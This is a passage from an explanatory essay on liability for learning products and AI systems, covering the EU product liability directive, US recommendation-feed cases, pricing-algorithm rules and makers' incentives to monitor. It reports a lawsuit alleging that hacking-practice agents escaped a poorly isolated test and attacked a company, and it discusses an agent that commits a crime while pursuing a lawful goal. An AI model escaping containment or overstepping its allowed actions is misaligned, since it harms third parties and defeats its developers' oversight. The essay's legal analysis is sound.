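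An unforeseen change can extend the maker's liability. Claims normally expire ten years after a product goes on the market, so claims about a product sold in January 2027 would expire in January 2037. Suppose that in January 2033 the product learns something that makes it more dangerous and that the maker did not foresee in its risk assessment. If this counts as a substantial modification, the law treats the result as a new product, and claims about it can continue until January 2043. Changes that the provider of a high-risk system planned and documented under the AI Act would not restart the ten-year period.

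The maker also owes just as much when other people influence what a product learns. If a stranger taught a defective household robot to do something dangerous, the maker would still have to compensate the injured person in full, though it might recover some of the money elsewhere.

The directive covers only certain kinds of harm, however, and many of the harms that people attribute to learning systems fall outside it:

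| Harm after a system learns something unexpected | Could the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A lift's doors crush a passenger's arm | Yes, if the lift was defective |
| A lift strands an executive, who misses a meeting and loses money | No, because he suffered no injury or damage to property |
| A feed contributes to a user's medically recognised depression | Possibly, if she can show a defect and a causal link |
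| A feed keeps a user up late | No, unless it damages her health |
| Pricing software makes petrol dearer | No |

So the executive in Matthias's example would get nothing under this directive, though he might have a claim under a contract or another national law.

### Whose choice a recommendation is

American courts have had to decide whether to attribute a feed's recommendations to the company that runs it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had helped the group by recommending its posts. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, calling the recommendation algorithms "merely part of" the platforms' infrastructure because they matched any content with whichever users were likely to view it.

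That describes the procedure accurately but gives little information about its results. The feed with calm and angry posts also applied the same procedure to every post, and it ended up 95% angry. The ruling is narrower than this language suggests, because the relatives sued under a law against knowingly giving terrorists substantial help. The court didn't decide whether a company must pay for designing a feed carelessly.

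A federal appeals court took a different view of recommendations in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after attempting a choking challenge from a video that TikTok had recommended to her. American law generally protects websites from liability for what other people post, but the court held that this protection didn't cover TikTok's recommendations, because they were TikTok's own expression. It let part of her mother's lawsuit continue without deciding whether TikTok was liable for the death.

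The court relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts as a form of expression. But the Supreme Court expressly did not decide whether this applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave, without any standards of the platform's own. A company therefore weakens its free speech claim if it says that its feed merely learned what users wanted, but if it says that the selection expresses its own judgment, it may have to answer for that judgment in court.

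Some legislators have avoided the issue by regulating personalization. California's SB 976, a 2024 law, restricts "addictive feeds" for children, roughly, feeds that choose posts using information about the user. The law would still cover a recommender with frozen parameters if it used a child's viewing history, but not a chronological feed of accounts the child had chosen to follow. A federal appeals court let most of the law stand in 2025.

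In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms. It awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used them since childhood, with Meta to pay 70%. Her lawyers had criticised features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. These features don't need to learn, so the verdict doesn't show that the jury thought adaptive systems especially dangerous. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about children's safety on its platforms.

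### Prices and runaway agents

Competition law has usually required proof of an agreement between sellers, which is hard to find if their programs learned separately to keep prices high. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, restricts "common pricing algorithms", meaning methods that two or more businesses use and that draw on competitors' data to influence prices. A spreadsheet could qualify, but two shops with separate programs that had each learned to punish the other's price cuts would not be using a common algorithm.

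The US Justice Department distinguished between learning and use in a settlement it proposed in November 2025 with RealPage, whose software recommends rents. RealPage agreed that its software would not use competitors' confidential data when calculating rents, but the company could still train its models on such data if the data were at least a year old. The limit on use matters because even a model that has stopped learning could react to a rival's latest rents.

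California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the July break-in at Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. California may struggle if the court asks whether OpenAI could have foreseen that hundreds of agents would attack that particular company. It has a much easier case if OpenAI needed only to foresee that agents practising hacking might get out of a badly isolated test.

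Criminal law leaves more room for a responsibility gap, because many crimes require intent. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers a user who gives an AI agent a lawful goal, which the agent pursues by committing a crime. The user didn't intend the crime, and the law doesn't recognise the agent as capable of intent. Krook proposes strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks.

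### Whether liability gives makers a reason to keep control

Strict liability can give a maker a financial reason to monitor what its product learns, even if nobody can predict what that will be. Suppose a learning heating system causes a fire in 2 of every 10,000 homes each year, and each fire does €50,000 of damage on average. The expected damage is then €10 per home each year. Monitoring the system and correcting it remotely would cost €4 per home and prevent three-quarters of the fires. A maker that pays for all the damage would spend €10 per home without monitoring, but €6.50 with it, made up of €4 for monitoring and €2.50 for the remaining damage.

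If the maker had to pay only when a court found it careless, it might pay nothing for fires that nobody could have foreseen. Not monitoring would then save it €4 per home and keep it from collecting evidence that it had known of a danger.

A maker might also try to escape liability by giving up its ability to update the product, which would be bad for safety because nobody could then correct a fault remotely. The directive makes this tactic risky, because a court can treat an unrestrained ability to learn as a defect that existed when the product was sold. The risk is smaller for a product that doesn't learn after sale, so the directive may also encourage some companies to turn learning off.

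The maker has less incentive to monitor if victims can't prove their claims. In the heating example, monitoring reduces the damage by €7.50 per home, but the maker saves that much only if every victim receives compensation. If victims successfully claim less than about 53% of the damage, the maker saves less than the €4 that monitoring costs.

The directive therefore makes claims easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if the company fails to comply or if its product lacks legally required records. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Under the Council of the European Union's text, she can show this difficulty without explaining how an AI system works. She must still suspect that the system caused the damage, which is harder after a gradual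 change in what she reads than after a fire.
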